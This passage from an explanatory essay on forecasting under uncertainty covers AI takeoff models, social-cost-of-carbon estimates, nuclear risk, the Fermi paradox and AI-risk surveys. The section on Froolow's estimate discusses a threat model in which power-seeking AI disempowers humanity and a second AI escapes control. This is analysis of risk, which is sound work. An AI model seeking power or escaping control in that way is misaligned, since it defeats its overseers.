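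The estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

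Lifland and colleagues combined the twofold pace with METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). On this measure, reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's August distribution, the chance of this outcome had been less than 4 percent.

After Lifland and colleagues filtered the simulation to match the 1.7-fold estimate, the median date for the SAR was February 2027, only three months away. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September. The filtered date is earlier because AI in the draws that passed the filter usually had better research taste by September 2026, about equal to a median human researcher's, and because the full model includes further acceleration from automation.

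They also tried adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the forecast later. Most draws that reached 1.7 in November had been climbing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, and the second condition removed the fastest-climbing ones.

### Why filtering works and when it fails

Filtering is a simple form of Bayesian updating, in which each draw's weight depends on how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 draws have slow parameters, and 1 percent of those match a new measurement. The other 1,000 have fast parameters, and 30 percent match. The filter keeps 90 slow draws and 300 fast ones, so the share of fast draws rises from 10 to 77 percent. The forecaster doesn't have to decide which parameter to change, and the remaining draws preserve any links between parameters.

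In this example, 3.9 percent of the draws survive. Running more draws solves the noise from such a small sample. A more serious problem is that the survivors come from the edges of the parameter distributions, where the modeller probably thought least about the exact shape. Two forecasters with the same medians but slightly different tails could get quite different survivors.

A strict filter also treats the measurement as exact, because it keeps only the draws very close to it. In an invented example, a model's speed-ups follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.25 and a 4 percent chance of exceeding 1.7. A new measurement gives 1.7, with a standard error of about 20 percent. Weighting each draw by how well it fits the measurement gives a central estimate of 1.43, because many more draws are near 1.4 than near 1.7, and a true value of 1.4 could easily produce a measurement of 1.7.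 A forecaster who had lost confidence in the model would rightly stay closer to the measurement, but would then have less reason to use the model for the rest of the forecast.

The worst case is when the model lacks the true cause of the surprise. The filter then keeps draws that match the evidence for the wrong reason. If extra computing power caused part of an acceleration but the model attributes all of it to AI, the surviving draws overstate AI's research ability. As the simulation continues, that ability feeds back into even faster progress.

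When most draws fail, the forecaster should therefore ask what the model got wrong before relying on the draws that remain. Lifland and colleagues did this, considering both different parameters and different equations, but they described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates for the error concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. They also infer that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have multiplied AI's uplift to research by a larger factor than before.

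Some clues were available in August, when the AI Futures Project's update included a list by Halstead of factors missing from the model. One was a rumoured backlog of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI system, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. Another was that nobody had updated the model's figures for computing power and staff since the previous December. Halstead also noted early results in which the latest AI matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

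### Tadepalli's objections

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings, then became less comfortable with the forecasts others drew from them. Several of Tadepalli's objections concern the structure of those forecasts.

The first concerns progress after the SAR. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65 percent. In their model, the SAR leads to such an AI through more of the same kind of progress. People who expect a long delay usually doubt this step, because AI companies may need slow-to-collect data from fields outside AI research. METR's evidence covers only AI research, so matching it can't show whether the model gets this step right.

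Tadepalli also proposes faster growth in experiment compute, the computing power used for experiments, as a rival cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Such growth is likely because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli expects AI's help and experiment compute to be about equally important. If they contributed equally to a doubling of the rate of progress, AI's help would account for a factor of 1.41, well below 1.7.

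The third objection is to the surveys. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli's own earlier analysis and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) both used them to show that AI's help could explain the whole acceleration. Tadepalli had calculated that a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. But the same model implies that, with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI.

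OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 percent of the computing power or 40 percent of the staff. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. These estimates probably understate AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

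Multiplying 1.12 by the 1.24 from experiment compute gives about 1.39. That would account for METR's lower estimate of 1.4 but leaves much of the twofold estimate unexplained. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a good reason to filter on a range of speed-ups and include draws in which experiment compute causes part of the speed-up, but it does not show that the acceleration is small.

Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models, which would be surprising if better internal AI were already decisive. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside the companies can compare their internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. Mowshowitz also warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates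 a lot.

### Using several models

The most direct way to allow for errors in the model itself is to run several models with different equations and combine their distributions, weighting each by how credible it seems. This works like drawing from clusters of estimates, and the combined distribution includes the disagreement between models as well as the spread within each.

In August the AI Futures Project combined three ways of estimating how far off the Automated Coder was, based on METR's time horizon, uplift to programmers and AI companies' revenue. It gave uplift the most weight, partly because the value an Automated Coder would need is clearer for that measure. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the methods differed only in how they set one requirement. They shared the rest of the AI Futures Model, so comparing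 their results could not reveal a mistake there. Within three months, METR had findings that were unexpected under the model.

The November update uses a more varied set of models. Extrapolating researchers' self-reported uplift gives a SAR in mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Extending the trend in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was helping a year earlier. These models have different equations, but several depend on data from one company, and an error in those data would shift their forecasts together.

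The weights on different models are also hard to justify, though past success helps a little. If one model gave an event a 4 percent chance and another gave it 20 percent, and the event happens, equal weights become 17 and 83 percent. But one surprise is weak evidence about which model will do better on the next question, and all the models may leave out the same factor.

### Widening the distribution by judgement

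Forecasters can also adjust a model's output by hand to allow for errors they can't identify. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland moved the median later to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, citing an earlier adjustment of the same kind. The original *AI 2027* model had given a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland had moved it to 2030, which looked more accurate by August 2026.

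Both adjustments made an early arrival less likely, but the next big surprise was faster progress. An allowance for unknown errors should usually add weight to both tails unless the forecaster has a specific reason to favour one. Even then, nobody can check whether ten percentage points is the right amount.

Judgement is easier to examine when the forecaster writes it as a rule. Halstead did this for the length of takeoff, giving 25 percent of draws a minimum of six months to allow for research steps that the model might omit. Each draw also got a maximum, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for faster hardware production. The numbers are guesses, but a critic can change one and rerun the calculation.

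### Testing models on past data

A modeller can fit a model to data up to some past date, run it forward and compare the results with what happened. This guards against choosing whichever equation looks best in hindsight. The test requires a record of what the model predicted beforehand, which is a good reason to archive every version.

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to compare with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The result depended on the averaging method, since weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent before the revision. Uplift was further behind schedule than the other measures in August, but in November METR's report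 put it ahead.

Other tests also conflict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most were too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. Because forecasts can be both too slow for benchmarks and too fast for everyday research, the most useful test of a takeoff model measures the speed of AI research, which is the quantity that drives the model.

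No past data can test the equations for fully automated research, because no company has fully automated its research. So a model could match every measurement up to the SAR and still be wrong about what happens afterward.

### Pindyck and the charge of false precision

Climate economists have argued about whether models with such gaps do more harm than good. In 2013 Pindyck wrote that integrated assessment models create "a perception of knowledge and precision" that is "illusory and misleading". One of his main targets was the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost output. Economists had little evidence about damage from severe warming, and he considered the equations they used completely ad hoc. Unlike Weitzman's dismal theorem, which concerns the tails of a distribution, this criticism applies even to moderate results.

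For example, one version of Nordhaus's model made damage depend on the square of the temperature. Weitzman kept that term and added a much steeper one, chosen so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of output. Both equations give a loss of about 1 percent at 2°C. At 6°C, the original gives a loss of 8 percent, and doubling its coefficient raises that only to 15 percent. Propagating even a generous range for that coefficient would therefore not produce a loss near Weitzman's 50 percent.

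John Weyant and other modellers replied that the models are mainly for learning how assumptions lead to results, and that policymakers have to weigh the costs and benefits of cutting emissions anyway. Without an explicit model, policymakers would use an unstated one that nobody could inspect. Lifland's "least bad" defence is similar. It justifies building a model and showing how the result changes with the equations, but not treating the model's 90 percent interval as if it covered 90 percent of what might happen.

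Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of extreme outcomes and the emission cuts needed to prevent them. His survey, published in 2019, gave a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne or more. Removing outliers and keeping only the experts who were most confident in their answers lowered it to between $80 and $100. This approach avoided the doubtful damage function, but the estimate still varied by a factor of two or more depending on which answers were included.

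## Choosing the mean, the median or a probability

A simulation gives thousands of outcomes, but the person using it often has to act on a single number. The right number depends on the decision, so two people with the same distribution may need different numbers.

### One distribution, several decisions

Someone facing a deadline needs the probability of missing it, which neither the median nor the mean gives. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI reaches full automation. The work takes 1.2 years, and officials start when takeoff begins. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, the safeguard comes too late in 20 percent of the draws that reach full automation. Officials who planned around the median takeoff of 2.9 years would expect to finish 1.7 years early, and those who used the mean of 5.1 years would expect an even larger margin.

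Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in 10 percent of these draws and less than 0.3 years in 1 percent. Starting five months before takeoff would therefore cut the chance of being late to 10 percent, and starting eleven months before would cut it to 1 percent.

How much risk of lateness to accept depends on what each kind of error costs. A safeguard that is ready too early costs money to maintain, and one that is ready too late leaves people unprotected. If both costs grow in proportion to the time involved, the total expected cost is lowest when:

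chance of being late = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

At that point, finishing slightly later would save as much in the draws with long takeoffs as it would add in the draws with short ones. For Davidson's distribution, this gives:

| Cost of a month late | Acceptable chance of being late | Time allowed after takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a month early | 50% | 2.9 years |
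| 4 times as much | 20% | 1.2 years |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 0.8 years |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 0.3 years |

The median is the right target only if early and late errors are equally bad. A government that plans around it treats a month without protection as no worse than a month of unnecessary upkeep.

The mean suits costs that add up. If monitoring AI companies costs $10 million for each year of takeoff, the expected bill is $51 million. A budget based on the median would be $29 million, which is too little on average because a few takeoffs last more than a decade. Only one takeoff will happen, so the real bill could be far from either figure, but an organisation that can absorb a large bill should still value the commitment at its mean cost.

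### Why regulators use means

Regulators who weigh costs against harms make this kind of choice repeatedly. Suppose a rule costs $30 for each tonne of pollution it prevents. A tonne has a 90 percent chance of doing $10 of harm and a 10 percent chance of doing $300. The median harm is $10, so a regulator who used medians would reject the rule. The mean is $39, so the rule saves $9 a tonne on average. A regulator who rejected hundreds of such rules, with independent uncertainties, would almost certainly do more harm than good.

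Means are also convenient because they can be added. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, estimated the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide in four sectors:

| Sector | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths related to temperature | $39 | $90 | $165 |
| Agriculture | −$23 | $84 | $263 |
| Energy use in buildings | $4 | $9 | $15 |
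| Sea-level rise | $0 | $2 | $4 |
| Sum of the rows above | $20 | $185 | $447 |
| Simulated total | $44 | $185 | $413 |

The four sector means add up to the mean of the total, but the sector percentiles don't add up to the total's percentiles, because the sectors rarely all turn out well or all badly in the same draw. An agency that added up 95th percentiles from separate studies would overstate the 95th percentile of the total.

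A drawback of using the mean is that it treats a 10 percent chance of losing $300 as no worse than a certain loss of $30, which economists call risk neutrality. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guide to regulatory analysis, told analysts to assume risk neutrality in general but allowed exceptions with a good justification. Someone who would pay extra to avoid a disaster needs information about the tail as well as the mean.

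### What simulation did to the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists have calculated it both from central runs and from simulations. Comparing the results could help measure how much propagation matters, though the published comparisons are harder to interpret than they look.

Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, simulated Nordhaus's DICE model, which normally runs at best-guess values. They varied climate sensitivity, which DICE sets at 3°C, and the exponent that controls how steeply damage rises with temperature, which DICE sets at 2. They let the exponent range from 1 to 5, with 2 the most likely. Even with 500,000 draws, the averages stayed close to the central run. The best policy ended carbon emissions after an average of 18 decades,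 compared with 20 in the central run. With no climate policy, the lowest consumption per person in any year averaged $6,610, compared with $6,620.

Those averages hide some disastrous draws. When both parameters are high, consumption falls far below today's level and the best policy ends emissions within the first decade. Such draws hardly affect the mean because they are rare. Under these distributions, only about 0.7 percent of draws combine a climate sensitivity above 6°C with an exponent above 4. But Ackerman and colleagues had little confidence that such draws are rare, and called their own distribution for the exponent "arbitrary" and "fact-free". With probabilities this doubtful, readers need to see the bad draws separately.

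The average of 18 decades is not a policy recommendation either, because in each draw DICE computes the best policy for a planner who knows the true climate sensitivity and exponent, while a real planner has to choose before knowing them. To find the best choice, the modeller would have to run each candidate policy unchanged through every draw and compare the mean results. It is easy to make the same mistake with takeoff models, for example by averaging each draw's best date to introduce a safeguard.

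The study gave no simulated social cost of carbon. A group of US agencies produced one the same year, in a technical document published by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2010). The group ran three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, under five economic scenarios, with 10,000 draws for each combination, and pooled the results with equal weights. It used three discount rates. At a rate of 3 percent, harm counts for 3 percent less with each year of delay. The mean harm from a tonne emitted in 2010 was $35.10 at a rate of 2.5 percent, $21.40 at 3 percent and $4.70 at 5 percent. The group also published the 95th percentile at the 3 percent rate, $64.90, largely because people might pay extra to avoid unlikely disasters.

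The results for the separate models, averaged over the five scenarios at the 3 percent rate, show why one summary may not be enough:

| Model | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | $28 | $56 |
| PAGE | $30 | $112 |
| FUND | $6 | $35 |

DICE and PAGE have almost the same mean, so they support nearly the same rules in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But PAGE's 95th percentile is twice DICE's, which matters to people who are especially worried about severe harm.

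It is hard to tell how much of these values came from propagation. EPA compares the DICE results with an earlier estimate from a central run, adjusted to the same year and prices. At a 5 percent discount rate, the earlier estimate and the simulated mean were both about $9. Uncertainty may still have had an effect, because the agencies had also changed the economic scenarios and the discounting method, and those changes may have offset it. No such comparison is available for PAGE, since its published estimates already came from simulations. But Ackerman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which simulation sharply raised PAGE's estimates. PAGE draws its damage exponent from a range of 1 to 3. The mean exponent is below 2, yet the average damage is higher than with a fixed exponent of 2, because the few draws near 3 produce such large damages.

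The IPCC had given "about 3°C" as the most likely climate sensitivity, and the agencies also had to decide whether to treat this as the mean, the median or the mode of their distribution. They chose the median, which gave a mean of 3.5°C and a 95th percentile of 7.1°C. The 95th percentile would have been 5.6°C if they had chosen the mean and 8.6°C if they had chosen the mode. A forecaster who borrows a "best estimate" should therefore find out whether it is a mean, a median or a mode before building a distribution around it.

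### Separating uncertainty from other changes

Rennert and colleagues reported a much larger rise. They started from a central run of DICE at $44 a tonne and arrived at a mean of $185 over 10,000 draws of a new model called GIVE. It would be natural to credit the difference to the treatment of uncertainty, but their own breakdown shows otherwise:

| Change | Estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Central run of DICE | $44 | |
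| GIVE's simulated climate and economy, with DICE's damage function and a 3% discount rate | $59 | $15 |
| New damage estimates for the four sectors | $80 | $21 |
| Discount rate lowered from 3% to 2% | $185 | $105 |

The lower discount rate accounts for 74 percent of the increase. The first change accounts for 11 percent, or $15. It introduces most of the propagation of uncertainty, but also a new climate model, new projections of growth and emissions, and a new method of discounting, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the $15 comes from propagation alone. Propagation could have added more than $15 if the other parts of that change lowered the estimate.

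The shares also depend on how one measures them. The first change multiplied the estimate by 1.34, the second by 1.36 and the third, to the discount rate, by 2.31. Measured by these ratios, the first change accounts for 20 percent of the rise and the discount rate for 58 percent. Ratios are probably fairer here, because the same change adds more dollars when it comes last and multiplies an estimate that earlier changes have already raised.

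A clean test would run GIVE once at central parameter values and compare the result with the mean of its own draws, using the same damage estimates and discount rate for both.

### Official use in 2026

The US government has stopped using these estimates. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its work. In May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their governing statutes plainly require. Clark, then acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies that still have to count emissions not to convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties are "too great". The guidance revoked a Biden administration value of $190 a tonne, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick,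 2025).

In February 2026 the administration also revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. The finding had created a legal duty to regulate those gases. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected several legal challenges.

Clark argued that dollar figures this uncertain mislead the public when agencies set them beside more certain costs. That is a reasonable objection to publishing $185 with no range. But when an agency adds up costs and benefits, it usually counts a harm with no dollar value as zero, which is also an estimate, and one well below Rennert and colleagues' 5th percentile of $44. Their range may be too narrow, because it omits several kinds of damage and possible errors in the equations, but that doesn't make zero a better estimate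 than the mean.

### Medians and means in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators began with medians and later switched to means. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full probabilistic risk analysis of commercial nuclear plants. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen assigned log-normal distributions to component failure rates, propagated them by simulation and reported medians. The study's best-known estimate was about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

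In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group was more confident that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. It also found the report hard to follow and said its executive summary described the contents poorly. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

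The complaint about error bounds matters far more for a mean than for a median. Suppose the frequency of core melts has a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 in 20,000 a year. If the 95th percentile is 6 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 11,000. If it is 30 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 2,400. The median is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell that the second estimate of the plant's safety is much less certain.

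The mean can also be read as a probability. If accidents are rare and nobody knows their true frequency, the chance of one next year is about equal to the mean of the possible frequencies, weighted by how likely each one is.

In its 1986 policy on safety goals, the NRC chose to compare mean estimates with its numerical objectives, partly because cost-benefit analysis usually uses means. Its later guidance on licence changes also uses means, and treats an increase in the frequency of core damage as very small if it is below 1 in a million a year. Suppose a proposed change has a median increase of 0.5 in a million and a 95th percentile ten times as high. The median is well below the limit, but the mean is 1.3 in a million, so the change needs closer examination.

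Using the mean gives analysts a reason to reduce real uncertainty, but it also makes the result depend on their judgement about the tail. In the example where the 95th percentile is 30 times the median, the mean is higher than 85 percent of the distribution. Two analysts who agree on the median could easily give means that differ several-fold. An analyst who reports a mean should therefore show how wide the distribution is.

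### The Fermi paradox

Some questions call for a probability even when the mean is very large. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people had seen no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Astronomers often approach this Fermi paradox with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins.

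Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from using a single value for each factor. Their toy model multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of intelligent life at each star. If every factor is set to the central value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the probability that it has none is less than 1 in 10^43. When they instead drew the nine factors at random, 21 percent of the simulated galaxies had no intelligent life.

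Propagating the uncertainty left the mean at 100 stars, because the factors are independent, but lowered the median to about 9. Many draws had far fewer than one star, so an empty galaxy, which was practically impossible in the central run, became unsurprising.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues used ranges based on current science. The range for how often life begins was by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that humanity is alone at about 52 percent for the galaxy and about 38 percent for the observable universe. These figures depend heavily on the range for the origin of life, which is partly a judgement. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of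 being alone in the galaxy was still 41 percent.

If a draw has an expected number of civilisations N, the chance that its galaxy is empty is about e^(−N). The overall chance of an empty galaxy is the arithmetic mean of these chances over all draws. In the last step of their calculation, Sandberg and colleagues approximated this mean by the share of draws with N below 1, after checking that it gave nearly the same answer.

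### The dispute over Froolow's estimate of AI risk

Froolow (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied the same sampling method to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. The essay adapts a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six steps. Two of the steps are that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive, and that an AI seeking power succeeds on a large enough scale. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

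Froolow then simulated 5,000 worlds. For each world, the program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers to get the risk. About 51 percent of the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of at least 50 percent. Low risks are so common because one low answer makes the product small, and high answers to the other steps can't compensate, since no probability exceeds 100 percent.

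Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each world's probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of worlds, and converts the result back to a probability. Critics accepted the distribution but objected to this summary. Someone deciding whether to bet on an event, or to pay for protection against it, needs the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The critics' figure for that mean was 9.65 percent, six times the headline estimate.

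To see the difference, suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent in six, 9 percent in three and 70 percent in one.

| Summary | Risk |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% |

If each world had 1,000 histories, catastrophe would happen in 30 histories across the six safest worlds, 270 across the next three and 700 in the most dangerous one. That is 1,000 catastrophes in 10,000 histories, or 10 percent. If a catastrophe does 100 units of damage and a safeguard that prevents it costs 5, buying the safeguard saves 5 units on average. A planner who used 2.2 percent would refuse to buy it, even though most of the danger comes from a world the planner considers quite possible.

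The critics are right about the number to use for such a decision. The Fermi paper supports them too, because its chance of an empty galaxy is an arithmetic mean over draws. Froolow borrowed its sampling method but summarised the results differently. As in the toy galaxy, drawing independent steps at random cannot lower the mean of their product. The fall to 1.6 percent therefore can't be an effect of propagation on the expected risk. (The drop from 18.7 to 9.65 percent must also have another cause, perhaps a different kind of average or a different version of the data.)

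A geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, and Froolow's data did come from a survey. As a compromise, one critic suggested pooling the answers for each step geometrically, carrying the remaining uncertainty through the model, and taking the arithmetic mean at the end. This separates pooling opinions from deciding what to do.

Froolow put less weight on the 1.6 percent figure than on the spread, and the essay's case about the spread is stronger. A society in a high-risk world might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety, while one in a low-risk world might treat AI more like natural pandemics. A plan for a middling risk might suit neither. Froolow therefore recommended preparing a strategy for each kind of world and spending much more on finding out which one we live in.

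In the ten-world example, that knowledge is worth up to 2.7 units. Without it, the planner buys the safeguard in every world, at a cost of 5 units. A planner who knew the true world would buy it only in the four riskier ones and accept a small expected loss in the other six, for an average cost of 2.3 units. If the risk were 10 percent in every world, the knowledge would be worth nothing, even though the mean risk would be the same.

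The spread has this value only if the possible worlds differ in something that people can discover in time. A 10 percent risk could be split into an even chance of a 1 or 19 percent risk, or into a 10 percent chance of near-certain disaster and a 90 percent chance of near-certain safety. A planner who can't tell which world they are in should act the same way under either split. In a takeoff model, the spread in r is useful because better data could show whether r is above or below 1 before AI does all the research.

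Froolow's spread also depends on the model. The essay calls the method "incredibly brittle" when parameters are correlated, and people who give a low probability for one step may well do so for others. If they do, keeping each respondent's answers together would raise the mean of the product. The six-step structure leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe, such as a second AI escaping control after people have contained the first, and adding them would make low-risk worlds rarer. The survey dates from 2022, so neither 1.6 nor 9.65 percent is a current estimate of the risk.

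## Reporting the forecast

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the first-named author of *AI 2027*, had pushed back his forecast by years. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

Kokotajlo did expect AI to take longer than before, but the newspapers had compared two different kinds of number. The old one, 2027, was the year he thought most likely. The new one came from running the AI Futures Model with median parameters. Those parameters were Eli Lifland's, which the model's website showed by default, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

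The AI Futures Project published a correction that month. It named the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror for both mistakes, and complained that some articles had implied the forecasters were once confident of 2027. It also listed each forecaster's past medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks:

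| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

(The changes treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year.)

The forecasters admitted they were partly to blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. The website had always had a note in the top left corner identifying the parameters as Lifland's, but that was not enough, so the forecaster's name has to appear next to the date.

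Corrections rarely spread as far as the original story. The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication's contact address, and only one replied, denying any error. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 in January. The actual delay was two and a half years, not seven, and 2034 was neither forecaster's median. The article was also out of date, because in April Kokotajlo had shortened his forecast for the Automated Coder by more than a year.

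A forecast with a median of 2030 can still include a substantial chance of AGI in 2027. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus mistakenly took Kokotajlo's later median of 2030 to mean that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027".

### What to include

Most of these misreadings are easier to prevent than to correct. A sound report gives the following, in this order:

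1. **The milestone, the conditions and the date of the forecast.** The definition should be precise enough for two people to agree on whether the milestone has happened. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues define the SAR and say that their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A government considering a slowdown needs to know that.

2. **Quantiles.** The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are a reasonable minimum. If the report includes a mean, it should explain how the modeller treated the tail.

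3. **The share of draws that never reach the milestone.** The reader also needs to know whether the quantiles include those draws.

4. **The share of draws on each side of any threshold,** such as the line between accelerating and slowing progress.

5. **The central run, labelled as one run at median parameters.** The label should say whose medians they are and where the run falls among the draws.

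6. **The main links between parameters.** If the modeller drew them independently, the report should say so.

7. **The model's raw output, separate from the authors' overall view.** Each adjustment needs a reason.

8. **The code,** with its version, the number of draws and the saved parameter sets.

The seventh item can matter more than it seems. In January 2026, Lifland's overall median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. The gap between his two medians was therefore about three years shorter than the gap between the model's. Combining one date from the model with the other from Lifland would give a takeoff length that matches neither forecast.

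### A specimen

Forethought's 2025 paper on the software intelligence explosion is more transparent than most papers, so it is a good test of the list. The table lists the published figures for each item and marks what is missing.

| Item | Forethought's standard model, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Milestone | At least 3, or at least 10, years of AI progress at recent rates within some one-year period. The clock starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. |
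| Conditions | Constant computing power; no pauses for safety or legal checks; capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently |
| Quantiles | 3 years is the 43rd percentile and 10 years the 82nd. Median, 10th and 90th percentiles: **not reported** |
| Draws that never arrive | Every draw starts after full automation. Chance that full automation never happens: **not reported** |
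| Sides of the threshold | About 60% of draws speed up at first and about 40% slow down |
| Central run | Shown as a curve. Figures: **not reported** (the published equations give 4.4 years of progress in the first year) |
| Links | r and p drawn independently. Tests of other links: **not reported** |
| Raw output | 57% for 3 years, 18% for 10 years |
| Authors' overall view | "Probably (~60%)" and "somewhat unlikely (~20%)", which are the raw results rounded. Probabilities that allow for growing computing power or a radically new approach: **not reported** |
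| Code | Code and an interactive version are online. Number of draws: **not given with the results** |

The quantiles in the table come from inverting the published probabilities. Forethought sensibly chose two thresholds that many readers will care about, but a reader interested in a five-year threshold has to estimate the probability from a graph. Interpolating between the two published points puts the median at a little under four years.

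The forecast's unit, years of progress, also needs explaining. Because Forethought credits software with only half of recent progress, a draw needs six years' worth of software improvement to count as three years of progress. The paper illustrates three years of progress with the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and the gap between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3, each about three years. These examples are probably more informative to most readers than the equivalent thousandfold rise in effective compute.

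The main results give 57 and 18 percent, while a later comparison gives 56 and 17 percent for what should be the same model. Separate sets of random draws would explain the differences, and readers could check this explanation if they knew the number of draws.

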